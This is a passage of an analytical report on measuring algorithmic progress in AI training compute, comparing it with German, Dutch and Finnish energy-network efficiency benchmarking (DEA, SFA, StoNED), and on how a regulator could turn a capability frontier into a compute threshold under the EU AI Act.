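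Developers may also train models to do well on the particular benchmarks in an index, which exaggerates progress. The pace varies between skills, and mathematics advanced fastest in Zhang and colleagues' tests across periods. Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold gain from shared progress took roughly two years, or about 3-fold a year for typical models.

These differences compound quickly. Suppose a score takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the same score will take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. If it falls by a factor of 20 each year, the score will take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

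### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

More data would not remove one source of error. Equations that combine compute and time usually assume that, among models released at the same time, compute is unrelated to the quality of the developer's methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that developers learn how good their methods are from small experiments and then decide how much compute to use. The bias arises as follows:

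1. At any given date, some developers have better methods than others, and the data don't record the difference.
2. Suppose the developers with better methods also train larger models. Large models then score well for two reasons, but the regression attributes both to compute, so its slope is too steep.
3. Compute has grown over time. With too steep a slope, that growth seems to explain too much of the improvement, which leaves too little for better methods.
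4. The estimated yearly fall in compute is therefore too small. If the developers with better methods train smaller models, each of these errors reverses and the estimate is too large.

A hypothetical example with two developers shows how large the error can be. Each releases one model a year for two years. Training with ten times as much compute adds 12 points to a model's score, and everyone's methods improve by 6 points a year, so the true rate is 10^(6/12), or 3.2 times a year. One developer always scores 3 points above the typical result for its compute, and the other always scores 3 points below. One of them trains with ten times as much compute as the other, and both increase their compute 3.2-fold in the second year.

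| | Points per tenfold compute | Points per year | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 12 | 6 | 3.2 times |
| Fitted, if the better developer uses more compute | 18 | 3 | 1.5 times |
| Fitted, if the better developer uses less compute | 6 | 9 | 32 times |

The equation fits all four scores perfectly in both cases, so nothing in the fit would warn the analyst.

Whitfill proves the general result for the amount of training data. In large samples, a positive correlation between the amount of data and the quality of methods makes the estimated rate of progress too low, and a negative correlation makes it too high, provided that it isn't too strongly negative. In Whitfill's simulations, which used the dataset sizes and dates from *Algorithmic progress in language models* and set true progress at 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation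 of −0.5 produced 93%. The exact figures depend on how much developers' methods are assumed to vary.

Either sign is plausible. A company with good engineers may be better at both collecting data and designing models, but a company with better methods may also beat its rivals without a huge training run, and so have little reason to pay for one. Whitfill found a hint of the second pattern. In controlled experiments, loss falls with the amount of data to the power of about 0.37, while the exponent estimated in the 2024 study was about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap would make the estimated rate about nine times too high on a logarithmic scale, so 3 times a year would become about 1.13 times. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the 2024 study's explanation for the discrepancy is the scale of the models in its data.

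All three frontier methods are limited by which models developers chose to train. In the invented case where the better developer uses more compute, DEA would draw its envelope through both models in each year. For the first year, it would estimate an attainable score of 37 at 10^24 FLOP, when the better developer could have scored 43. It would also estimate that the compute needed for a score of 55 fell only 1.5-fold. The standard SFA slope would also be too steep, because inefficiency would fall as compute rises. A quantile frontier at 10^24 FLOP would miss any skilled developers who train only larger models.

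Ho and colleagues estimate the slope from a single model family. This mostly avoids the bias, because all the models share the same methods, but it leaves few models to estimate from. It can also introduce a different distortion. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3.1 models on the same text regardless of model size, so more compute within that family means only more parameters, and Whitfill and colleagues saw the gains level off among the largest models.

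The cleanest remedy is an experiment that assigns compute or methods at random. Otherwise, Whitfill suggests looking for something that changes a developer's compute without affecting its methods. A late delivery of chips might work, if it didn't also delay research.

### Gains that grow with scale

A single yearly rate also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute for every model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The paper's current revision gives 7.9 and 29 at about the same scales.

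The growing gap follows from the two scaling laws that the paper fits to its experiments:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067).

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power of 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as its compute to the power of 0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

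Most of the other changes the paper tested gave roughly constant savings. These included newer ways of tracking word order and of keeping the numbers inside a model in a stable range. Together, all the tested changes, including the move from LSTMs, saved a factor of 7.9 at small scale, but multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7. An analyst who multiplies published gains can therefore badly overestimate progress.

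At the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolated total gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. At 10^16 FLOP, it may be only about 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year. The move to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 in the 3,360-fold gain, compared with 7.2 in the 2024 study, which used one factor for all scales. The Chinchilla research accounts for a further factor of 3.7, because it corrected an earlier rule that gave large models too little training data.

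*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, offers a rough check at small scale. Nanochat, a recent model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay's guess is that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from running the hardware better, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data. Only the last two clearly reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year.

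Gains that depend on scale raise the frontier and change its slope. For example, the invented frontier could have moved from 40 + 12(z − 24) to 43 + 15(z − 24) in a year.

| Score | Compute needed before (FLOP) | Compute needed after (FLOP) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10^23 | 10^23 | None |
| 40 | 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1.6 times |
| 52 | 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 times |
| 64 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4.0 times |

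For a developer whose score rose from 28 to 52, the Malmquist index would give a frontier shift of 1.6, the geometric mean of 1 (no change) and 2.5. An analyst who applied that factor to a score of 64 would estimate the compute needed at 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 2.5 times the correct figure. When the frontier shifts by different amounts at different levels of compute, analysts have to estimate it again at each level.

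Some improvements may help small training runs more than large ones. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but a student model can't normally use it to surpass every available teacher. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites work suggesting that filtering out poor training data helps small training runs but eventually harms very large ones. Epoch AI's survey argues that better data accounts for much of recent progress, so it is uncertain whether improvements since 2023 have favored small or large runs overall.

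The measured rate also depends on which older method serves as the reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. Their advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year as compute rises. The paper assumes that their advantage over ordinary Transformers is a constant factor of 2, so it would not grow from year to year. A regulator needs to know how much more a developer can now get from a given amount of compute, so the useful reference is last year's methods at the same compute, not LSTMs.

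Forethought, using an earlier version of the paper, estimates that the efficiency of methods doubled about every 7 months as compute rose. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled every 13 months, and most of the gain would still have come from the single move to Transformers. Forethought also questions the constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, citing estimates of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP.

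### How far the small experiments reach

The largest Transformer in the experiments behind these figures had only 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips. All the experiments used less than about 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU threshold, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17. The 2023 figure comes from extending the fitted lines by more than four orders of magnitude.

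Over that distance, a small error in a slope produces a very large error in the estimated gain. When the paper changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The paper's earlier version gave a gain of more than 20,000-fold, about six times the current estimate. The experiments are good evidence that gains can depend on scale, but they don't establish how large the gains are at 10^25 FLOP.

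Poor settings could also exaggerate the gap. Researchers have spent years learning to scale up Transformers and much less time learning to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope. The experiments didn't vary the training data, and they left out post-training and methods introduced after 2023. They also measured loss, while regulators care about what a model can do. Forethought thinks that reasoning training probably depends strongly on scale too, since a model must already solve some problems before it can learn from rewards, but found no conclusive evidence.

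### Acceleration at Anthropic

These estimates all mainly describe progress up to 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more recent and draws on evidence from inside a leading developer. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw performance data for both released and unreleased models, and figures on training compute, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

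METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of it came from AI assistance.

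This is a rate of growth in capability, so it can't replace the 10 in "10 times a year". A rough conversion is possible using figures from Ho and colleagues, who found that leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, of which about 0.30 came from better methods, leaving 0.25 for compute. If the total rose 1.4-fold and compute still contributed 0.25, better methods would have to contribute 0.52, and the compute needed for a given score would fall about 22-fold a year instead of 6-fold. If the total rose 1.9-fold, the yearly fall would be more than 100-fold. These figures are not credible as estimates, because they apply a slope from older Llama models to very different ones, but they show that a moderate acceleration in capability can mean a very large change in the compute needed for a given score.

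Outsiders can't check the assessment in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The frontier may therefore have moved further inside the company than public data show, while rivals have yet to catch up.

Public benchmark scores offer another way to detect an acceleration, though an unreliable one. Ho and colleagues tested a method on simulated data and found that it could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. On real data, the method estimated a 1.95-fold speed-up in April 2024, just below the twofold change it was set to flag.

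## How energy regulators use frontier estimates

Frontier estimates have affected the income of electricity and gas networks for decades. A local network is a monopoly, so a regulator limits what it may charge. Many regulators set that limit partly by comparing each company's costs with those of the best performers. Britain began doing this for electricity in 1993, according to *The role of benchmarking in incentive regulation* (Pollitt, 2026). Germany, unusually, wrote DEA and SFA into the regulation, and its highest civil court has examined how the regulator applied both.

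### Four scores for each operator

Germany's energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, compares the efficiency of network operators before each five-year regulatory period. Under the current procedure, described in its *Efficiency benchmarking*, operators with more than 30,000 customers must take part, while smaller ones can choose a flat score based on the previous period's average. The flat score was 87.5% in the first period and 97.01% in the fourth.

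The input is an operator's total cost, minus costs permanently outside its control. The regulator also calculates a second version with standardised capital costs, to even out differences in equipment age and assumed lifetime. The outputs describe the job the operator has to do. *Effizienzvergleich II* (2023), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), lists five for the gas period that began in 2018: pipe volume, yearly peak load, the number of meters, the number of exit points above 5 bar, and network length weighted by soil type.

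A score of 92% means that a best-practice operator would do the same job for 92% of the cost. This is the horizontal reading of the frontier, with cost in place of training compute. Each operator gets four scores, from two methods applied to two versions of cost, and the regulator uses the highest. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Opening remarks* (2024) add that no operator receives less than 60%, and that the DEA assumes constant returns to scale, so small operators get no allowance for their size.

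The two methods can disagree widely. BDEW, VKU and GEODE (2014), three industry associations, compared results for 132 operators. SFA scores averaged 93.4% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, while DEA scores averaged 84.4% with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.48. Lower and more scattered DEA scores are expected because DEA counts all noise as inefficiency. In the gas comparison, 150 of the 183 operators got their final score from SFA.

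Taking the highest of several noisy scores also makes operators look better than they are. If the four scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest would be about 4 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller because the four scores share much of their data.

Before calculating the final scores, the regulator looks for outliers. For DEA, the dominance test checks whether removing one operator significantly changes the efficiency of the others, and the superefficiency test compares an operator with a frontier drawn without it. For example, B, one of the six invented AI models, scored 40, while the frontier without B is at 36 at that point, so B's superefficiency is 40/36, or 1.11. For SFA, the regulator uses Cook's distance, which measures how much a regression changes when one observation is left out.

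An operator removed as a DEA outlier no longer affects other operators' scores, but it can still receive a score of 100%. BDEW, VKU and GEODE (2019) complained that the two DEA outlier tests missed obviously unusual companies.

Operators can also ask for an individual correction. According to the state regulator Regulierungskammer Hessen (2023), they must prove that their network has a special feature which the chosen outputs don't adequately cover and which raises their costs by at least 3%.

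### From a score to a revenue cap

Suppose an operator has yearly costs of €100 million, of which €20 million is outside its control. The other €80 million enters the comparison, with these results:

| | Recorded capital costs | Standardised capital costs |
|---|---|---|
| DEA | 80% | 88% |
| SFA | 88% | 92% |

Under the current rules the operator's score is 92%, so the regulator treats €73.6 million of the €80 million as efficient and €6.4 million as inefficient. The operator has five years to remove the inefficient part, so its cap includes 80% of it in the first year, 60% in the second, and none in the fifth. The first cap is 20 + 73.6 + 0.8 × 6.4, or €98.7 million.

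New rules will apply to gas from 2028 and to electricity from 2029. The regulator will average the DEA and SFA scores for each version of cost and use the higher average. For this operator the averages are 84% and 90%, so its score falls to 90% and €8 million of its costs counts as inefficient. Under the new timetable in VKU's *NEST-Festlegungen* (2026), a guide for municipal utilities, the cap includes 67% of the inefficient costs in the first year, 33% in the second and none from the third.

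| Year | Cap under current rules (€ million) | Cap under new rules (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 97.4 |
| 2 | 97.4 | 94.6 |
| 3 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| 4 | 94.9 | 92.0 |
| 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

Over five years, the operator loses €19.2 million under the current rules and €32 million under the new ones. If the regulator had used the lowest of the four scores, 80%, with the current timetable, the loss would have been €48 million. The operator's network and costs are the same in every case, but its loss depends heavily on the rule for combining the methods.

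This example leaves out some adjustments. Actual caps also rise with consumer prices, minus a general productivity factor that Pollitt gives as 0.91% a year for the current period, and change with new investment.

### A false entry and eight pipelines

The 2023 ruling began when a gas operator objected to its score of 94.6555%. One of its complaints concerned another operator, which had reported a wrong figure for one of the five outputs. The error made that operator a benchmark leader in DEA and lowered the scores of many others. The regulator found the mistake after it had sent out provisional scores, and correcting it changed the scores of most operators in the comparison.

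A second operator reported a similar mistake in May 2021. Correcting it would have lowered 105 scores by an average of 0.43 points and raised 54 by an average of 0.18. The court accepted the regulator's decision not to reopen everyone's caps in the fourth year of the period. It also gave the regulator wide discretion over methods, saying judges should intervene only if a method is unsuitable from the outset or another is clearly superior.

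The court sided with the operator on two other points, concluding that the model favoured companies with unusual networks and that the outlier tests had not corrected this. Eight of the 183 companies ran long-distance pipelines without supplying a local area. All eight scored 100%, compared with 14 of the other 175. In DEA, a company that produces a lot of one output for its cost can count as fully efficient however little it produces of the others. A long-distance pipeline can have a very high peak load for its cost while serving hardly any meters. The outlier tests removed two of the eight, but the other six helped to form the frontier and accounted for more than a quarter of the direct influences on other operators' DEA scores.

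A DEA study of AI models that treats several benchmarks as separate outputs could run into the same problem. A model trained almost entirely for mathematics might define the frontier and make general-purpose models look inefficient. However, a safety regulator might still want to know about the mathematics model.

The other successful point concerned the SFA scores, the highest of which was 96.97%, while 23 operators had reached 100% in DEA. SFA scores fall short of 100% even when the estimate is sound, because the method assigns some expected inefficiency even to a company exactly on the frontier, as it did to model B. But the ordinance requires a score of 100% for operators found to be efficient, and the court held that this applied to each method. It suggested that the regulator could raise the SFA scores to meet the requirement.

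The Netherlands had a worse experience with a simpler approach. Its regulator applied DEA to 19 electricity distributors in 2000, without checking the results against another method or adjusting for local conditions. Pollitt counts 300 court cases that followed. The Dutch regulator later abandoned individual frontier scores and now starts from the industry's average costs.

### The reform of 2025

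Germany is changing its rules because the Court of Justice of the European Union found in 2021 that government ordinances gave the regulator too little independence. The Bundesnetzagentur (2025) published its own replacement rules on 10 December 2025. Besides the new averages and the shorter timetable, they end the upward scaling of SFA scores. The 2023 ruling had relied on the ordinance's wording, which the new rules replace. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Consultations on methodology determinations for electricity and gas* (2025) kept both DEA and SFA, although Pollitt describes the reform as dropping DEA.

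Averaging should reduce the bias towards high scores. With the same independent errors of 4 points, the better of two averages would be about 1.6 points too high, while the highest of four scores would be about 4 points too high. But the new rules are more generous to the weakest operators, since the minimum score rises to 70%, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Energy & Infrastructure*.

Operators opposed several of the changes. BDEW, VKU and GEODE (2025) wanted to keep the highest of the four scores and argued that an efficient operator must be able to reach 100% in every calculation. Thüga, a group of municipal utilities, also asked in its *Stellungnahme zu Festlegungsverfahren der großen Beschlusskammer Energie* (2025) to keep the scaling of SFA scores and the efficiency bonus, which can raise a score to as much as 105%. The Bundesnetzagentur expects the reform as a whole to raise electricity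 distributors' revenue by 1.4%, because other parts are more favourable to them.

The choice of participants also affects the scores. When the regulator planned to change the threshold for taking part, Polynomics (2025), a consultancy working for the industry, examined how this would affect the distribution of efficiency scores. Under SFA, adding less efficient operators can lower the scores of the existing ones, because it increases the estimated spread of inefficiency and the method then attributes more of every operator's shortfall to inefficiency and less to noise. Adding many poor fine-tuned models to an AI data set could have the same effect.

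The reform will also use SFA in a new way. If an electricity distributor's workload grows during the period, for instance because it has more connections, the SFA coefficients will determine how much its allowance for operating costs increases. An error in the slope of the estimated cost function will then directly affect revenue. In July 2026 the regulator went beyond cost and announced indicators of distributors' reliability and performance (Bundesnetzagentur, *Energy transition competence and digitalisation*, 2026).

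### Finland and the 2013 comparison

Finland adopted StoNED, the hybrid of DEA and SFA, for electricity distribution in 2012. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, describes a Finnish system that applied StoNED to operating costs and used standard unit costs for capital.

*What is the best practice for benchmark regulation of electricity distribution?* (Kuosmanen, Saastamoinen and Sipiläinen, 2013) compared StoNED with DEA and SFA. On the real Finnish data, the three methods gave highly correlated efficiency estimates but very different cost targets. Methods can therefore agree on which companies are more efficient and still disagree on how much a company should spend. A compute threshold depends on the level of the frontier, so agreeing on how AI models rank would not be enough to set one.

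Kuosmanen and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data, for which they knew the true costs, to find out which method came closest to them. They designed the simulation to resemble the Finnish data and the regulator's model.

| Method | Root mean squared error with 100 companies | Reported pattern or cause |
|---|---|---|
| StoNED | 4% | Improved with more companies |
| DEA | About 10% | Became worse with more companies |
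| SFA | 144% | Wrong formula and closely correlated variables |

The DEA result fits that method's known weakness with noisy data. The SFA result is less general. The simulation followed the specification of a regulator that had just adopted StoNED, a method Kuosmanen had helped to develop. Pollitt cites a later comparison on 9,400 simulated data sets, where StoNED did relatively well with noisy data but SFA also did well in general. An AI study with training compute as its only input would have no correlated inputs to separate, although it could still use the wrong formula.

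### Networks and AI models

Energy regulators have much better data than is publicly available for AI, where developers often don't publish their training compute. German operators must supply audited costs and network details, and each receives four data summaries to check. But the gas case shows that compulsory reporting doesn't prevent errors, and that one wrong entry can move a frontier built from 183 companies.

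Energy and AI regulators also differ in how many comparable cases they have. Germany has enough distribution networks to run both methods, but only four electricity transmission operators. The regulator had planned to compare those four with operators abroad. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Efficiency benchmarking for transmission system operators* reports that this comparison was not robust enough for the third period, so the regulator used an engineering model of an ideal network instead. The largest AI models are more like the transmission operators than the distribution networks, because so few of them have reliable compute figures. An AI regulator can't use an engineering model instead, because nobody knows how to specify the best possible training run.

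Network technology also changes slowly enough for old data to remain useful. Costs from 2025 will help determine German gas revenues until 2032. At 0.91% a year, productivity would rise by about 7% over those seven years. If the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall about 2,200-fold over the same time. The legal process is slow too. The regulator set the disputed gas score in January 2020, and the court overturned it in September 2023, after the five-year period had ended.

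Network regulators usually resolve doubts in the company's favour. Pollitt notes that adjustments almost always increase a company's revenue, and that Britain currently expects its distributors to reach only the 85th percentile of efficiency by the third year. Errors also cost fairly little. In a British review for 2005, a 5% change in United Utilities' efficiency score was worth about £3.4 million, or 1.5% of its allowed revenue. If a score is too generous, customers pay slightly too much until the regulator can correct it in the next period.

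A safety regulator may want the opposite rule, because underestimating capability is the worse error for it. It could run several methods and use the highest estimate of the attainable score. But that estimate would come from whichever method overestimates most. For the six invented models, that would be DEA with constant returns, which predicts impossible scores above 100. The regulator would have to reject unsuitable methods before choosing the highest estimate.

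An AI regulator would also have to treat outliers differently. When the Bundesnetzagentur removes an extreme company, the other operators' scores tend to rise, which is cautious if the aim is to avoid unfair cuts. Removing an extreme AI model lowers the estimated frontier and may exclude the model that matters most. An AI regulator could use the same tests to find such models, but should retest them before deciding whether to leave them out.

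## Turning a frontier estimate into a threshold

Germany's energy regulator follows a published rule when it turns an efficiency score into a revenue cap. No government appears to have published a similar rule for turning a capability frontier into a compute threshold, but the methods described so far suggest one:

1. Choose the capability of concern.
2. Choose a test score that stands for it.
3. Use the frontier to find the least training compute that can reach that score.
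4. Lower the figure to allow for error.
5. Lower it again to allow for better methods while the threshold is in force.
6. Set a date for reviewing it.

### Choosing the score

Suppose a regulator is worried about models that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It could test models directly by giving amateurs a harmless laboratory task and comparing those who have a model's help with those who don't. Such trials take too long to run on the hundreds of models that a frontier estimate needs, so the regulator would run them on a few and look for a benchmark score that separates the models that helped from those that didn't. If no model scoring below 45 helped and every model scoring above 55 did, 50 would be a reasonable dividing line, give or take about 5 points.

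This is the weakest step in the procedure. A dividing line drawn between a few models may not hold for the next one. A model trained mainly on biology could be dangerous at a score of 40, while one trained mainly on mathematics could score 60 and be no help in a laboratory. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* warns that benchmarks must match the capability of interest, and that coding tests would not help judge biological ones (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025).

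Harm also depends on things that no test of a model measures. Heim and Koessler mention the number and skill of malicious actors and how well society copes with attacks. Erben and colleagues add that a capability may become less dangerous once other AI models help defend against it. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability scores with safety benchmarks, but describes the safety benchmarks as still in development.

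EU law makes a threshold easier to set by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. A regulator then needs only to compare a model with a reference model, not to test whether it causes harm. But the resulting threshold identifies advanced models, which may or may not be dangerous.

Once the regulator has a score, it can calculate the training compute at which the frontier reaches that score. In the six-model example, the frontier rises from 40 at 10^24 FLOP to 52 at 10^25. A score of 50 is ten-twelfths of the way from 40 to 52, which on a log scale of compute corresponds to 10^24.83, or 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold there would cover models D and F, which score above 50, and also E, which scores 45.

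### How large a margin

To set a margin, the regulator first has to express its uncertainty in terms of compute. The frontier rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a standard error of 3 points in its height corresponds to 0.25 orders of magnitude. If the dividing line of 50 has a standard error of 5 points, that corresponds to 0.42 orders of magnitude. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is about 0.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly three in either direction.

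The margin also depends on which mistake is worse. Let *a* be the cost of each order of magnitude by which the threshold is too high, which lets dangerous models escape. Let *b* be the cost of each order of magnitude by which it is too low, which burdens harmless ones. Raising the threshold slightly adds *a* times the chance that it is already too high, and saves *b* times the chance that it is too low. The two balance when

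chance that the threshold is too high = b / (a + b).

This is the same trade-off as the pinball loss in quantile regression. If missing dangerous models is nine times as bad as burdening harmless ones, the regulator should accept a 10% chance that the threshold is too high. The table applies the rule to a score of 50, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

| Cost of missing, relative to burdening | Accepted chance of being too high | Threshold if the error is 0.25 (FLOP) | Threshold if the error is 0.5 (FLOP) |
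|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.8 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 20% | 4.2 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 9 | 10% | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 49 | 2% | 2.1 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^23 |

At 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold still covers only D, E and F, so the margin adds no models in this example. At 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, it also covers B and C, although neither comes near 50.

In practice, the harm from a misplaced threshold is not proportional to the size of the error. Small models far outnumber large ones, so each further cut to the threshold burdens more developers than the one before, while a catastrophic model missed by the threshold may do as much harm just below it as far below it. The right margin also depends on the duties the threshold triggers. If developers only have to file a notification, *b* is small and the regulator can set a wide margin, but if they face months of testing, the margin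 should be narrower. A regulator could therefore reasonably set a low threshold for notification and a higher one for testing.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a much stricter use of thresholds, an international agreement that prohibits training runs above a set size. Both kinds of error would do far more harm under such an agreement. It would stop harmless projects completely, and Barnett argues that missing a dangerous model might be impossible to reverse, because governments couldn't verify that its developer had deleted every copy.

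### Drift and the review date

The compute needed for a score of 50 falls as methods improve. The table shows this fall at two of the yearly rates researchers have estimated, and its figures include no margin for error.

| Time from now | If efficiency improves 3 times a year (FLOP) | If it improves 10 times a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6.8 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Six months | 3.9 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
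| One year | 2.3 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| Two years | 7.6 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^22 |

After two years, the two rates give figures that differ by a factor of 11, more than any margin in the previous table. Applying the margin for a cost ratio of 9 and an error of 0.5 would lower the figures to 1.7 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

A regulator that allows for two years of drift in advance also starts with a threshold that is far too low. Epoch AI's database has about 521 models that reached or may have reached 10^23 FLOP, and most of them are presumably harmless. Frequent reviews are the better solution. To keep drift between reviews below a factor of two, a regulator would have to review the threshold every seven and a half months at the slower rate and every three and a half months at the faster one.

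Even frequent reviews only postpone the problem if methods keep improving. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become unworkable eventually, for instance if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. In the six-model example, one A100 running at full speed for a year could train a model that scores 50 after about six years of progress at the slower rate, or about three at the faster one.

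### What each method supplies

All three frontier methods can estimate the compute needed for a score of 50, but they give different figures and can mislead a regulator in different ways.

| Method | Compute for a score of 50 (FLOP) | Scores above the best on record | Evidence on error | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA, variable returns | 6.8 × 10^24 | No answer | Bootstrap, which ignores noise | One inflated score can lower the threshold |
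| SFA, half-normal, fitted to the six models | 1.5 × 10^25 | Extends the line | Standard errors that depend on assumed distributions | Can mistake inefficiency for noise and set the threshold too high |
| 0.98 quantile line | 6.8 × 10^24 | Extends the line | Coverage tests on later models | Too few models at high compute |

DEA and the quantile line agree only because both pass through B and D. SFA's frontier is the average line here. A threshold of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would miss D, which scored 52 with 10^25 FLOP. Extending the quantile line to a score of 70, higher than any on record, gives 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

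A quantile curve suits the procedure best where models are plentiful, because a regulator can check it for drift against each new batch of models. Near the legal thresholds, there are too few usable models for any of the three, and a single well-documented model can be more informative. If a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP scores 50 and the score holds up in a retest on new questions, a threshold of 6.8 × 10^24 is too high, even if the fitted curve implies otherwise.

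### The case for raising the EU's threshold

In a study published in October 2025 by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the present threshold covers more models than the regulator can properly assess, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The Centre published this and other studies by outside experts to help put the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models into practice, but they don't represent the Commission's position.

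They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they advise against trying to track a fixed level of capability as methods improve. To cover the top 20 models, the regulator needs to estimate how much compute developers are using but doesn't need to estimate a capability frontier.

The two aims also move the threshold in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that follows the largest models would rise 16- to 25-fold in two years. One that follows a fixed capability would fall 9- to 100-fold over the same period at the rates used above. If both started at the same figure, they would then differ by a factor of about 140 to 2,500. Much of the disagreement about whether to raise or lower the EU's threshold comes from this choice of aim, and better data on the frontier would not settle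 it.

Erben and colleagues accept that dangerous capabilities will spread to smaller models. They want other rules to deal with that and would lower the threshold only as a last resort. For updates, they considered three arrangements:

- a formula, such as a tenth of the largest known training run
- reviews at fixed dates
- continuous assessment by a permanent expert body

They suggest reviews twice a year and lean towards a permanent body, which could build expertise and react to a breakthrough between reviews. Regulators would also publish the range they expect for future thresholds, since a training run can take two to six months and developers need to plan.

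They write that two developments would undermine their approach: efficiency improving faster than compute grows, or developers continuing to improve the same base models with post-training that adds little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of the second, but in December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many far less. Some of these models had set new capability records, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Unless the legal total includes training stages that McCandlish left out, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of a leading developer's new models. That is a serious objection to the figure, even for a regulator that wants to cover only the top 20.

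### A capability score for the same law

Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote a companion study on how to recognise high-impact capabilities from test results. They applied principal component analysis to more than 30 models' results on four benchmarks, and used the first component, which they interpret as general capability, to set the weights:

| Benchmark | Weight | Result of an invented model | Weight × result |
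|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| MATH Level 5 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.85 | 1.68 |

HumanEval is a set of programming problems. A model's score is the total of the last column minus 5.25, which gives 0.87 for the invented model. The regulator chooses a reference model, whose score becomes the cut-off. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the cut-off is 0.99, so the invented model is below it. Five more percentage points on GPQA Diamond would raise the invented model's score to 1.04.

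Testing would happen in stages to keep costs down. In the study's example, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a general test, needs no further tests. The more expensive tests, in which the model works on software and machine learning projects, come last. This saves small developers money, but a model specialised in one dangerous field could score too low on the general test to be given the others.

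A developer could also deliberately make its model score badly on the benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, because developers use the same benchmarks to advertise their models. They would also rely on whistleblowers. If the regulator got much better results with the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's results would count. Every six months, the regulator would replace benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved and update the cut-off. As the cut-off rises, some models will drop out of the category without becoming less capable.

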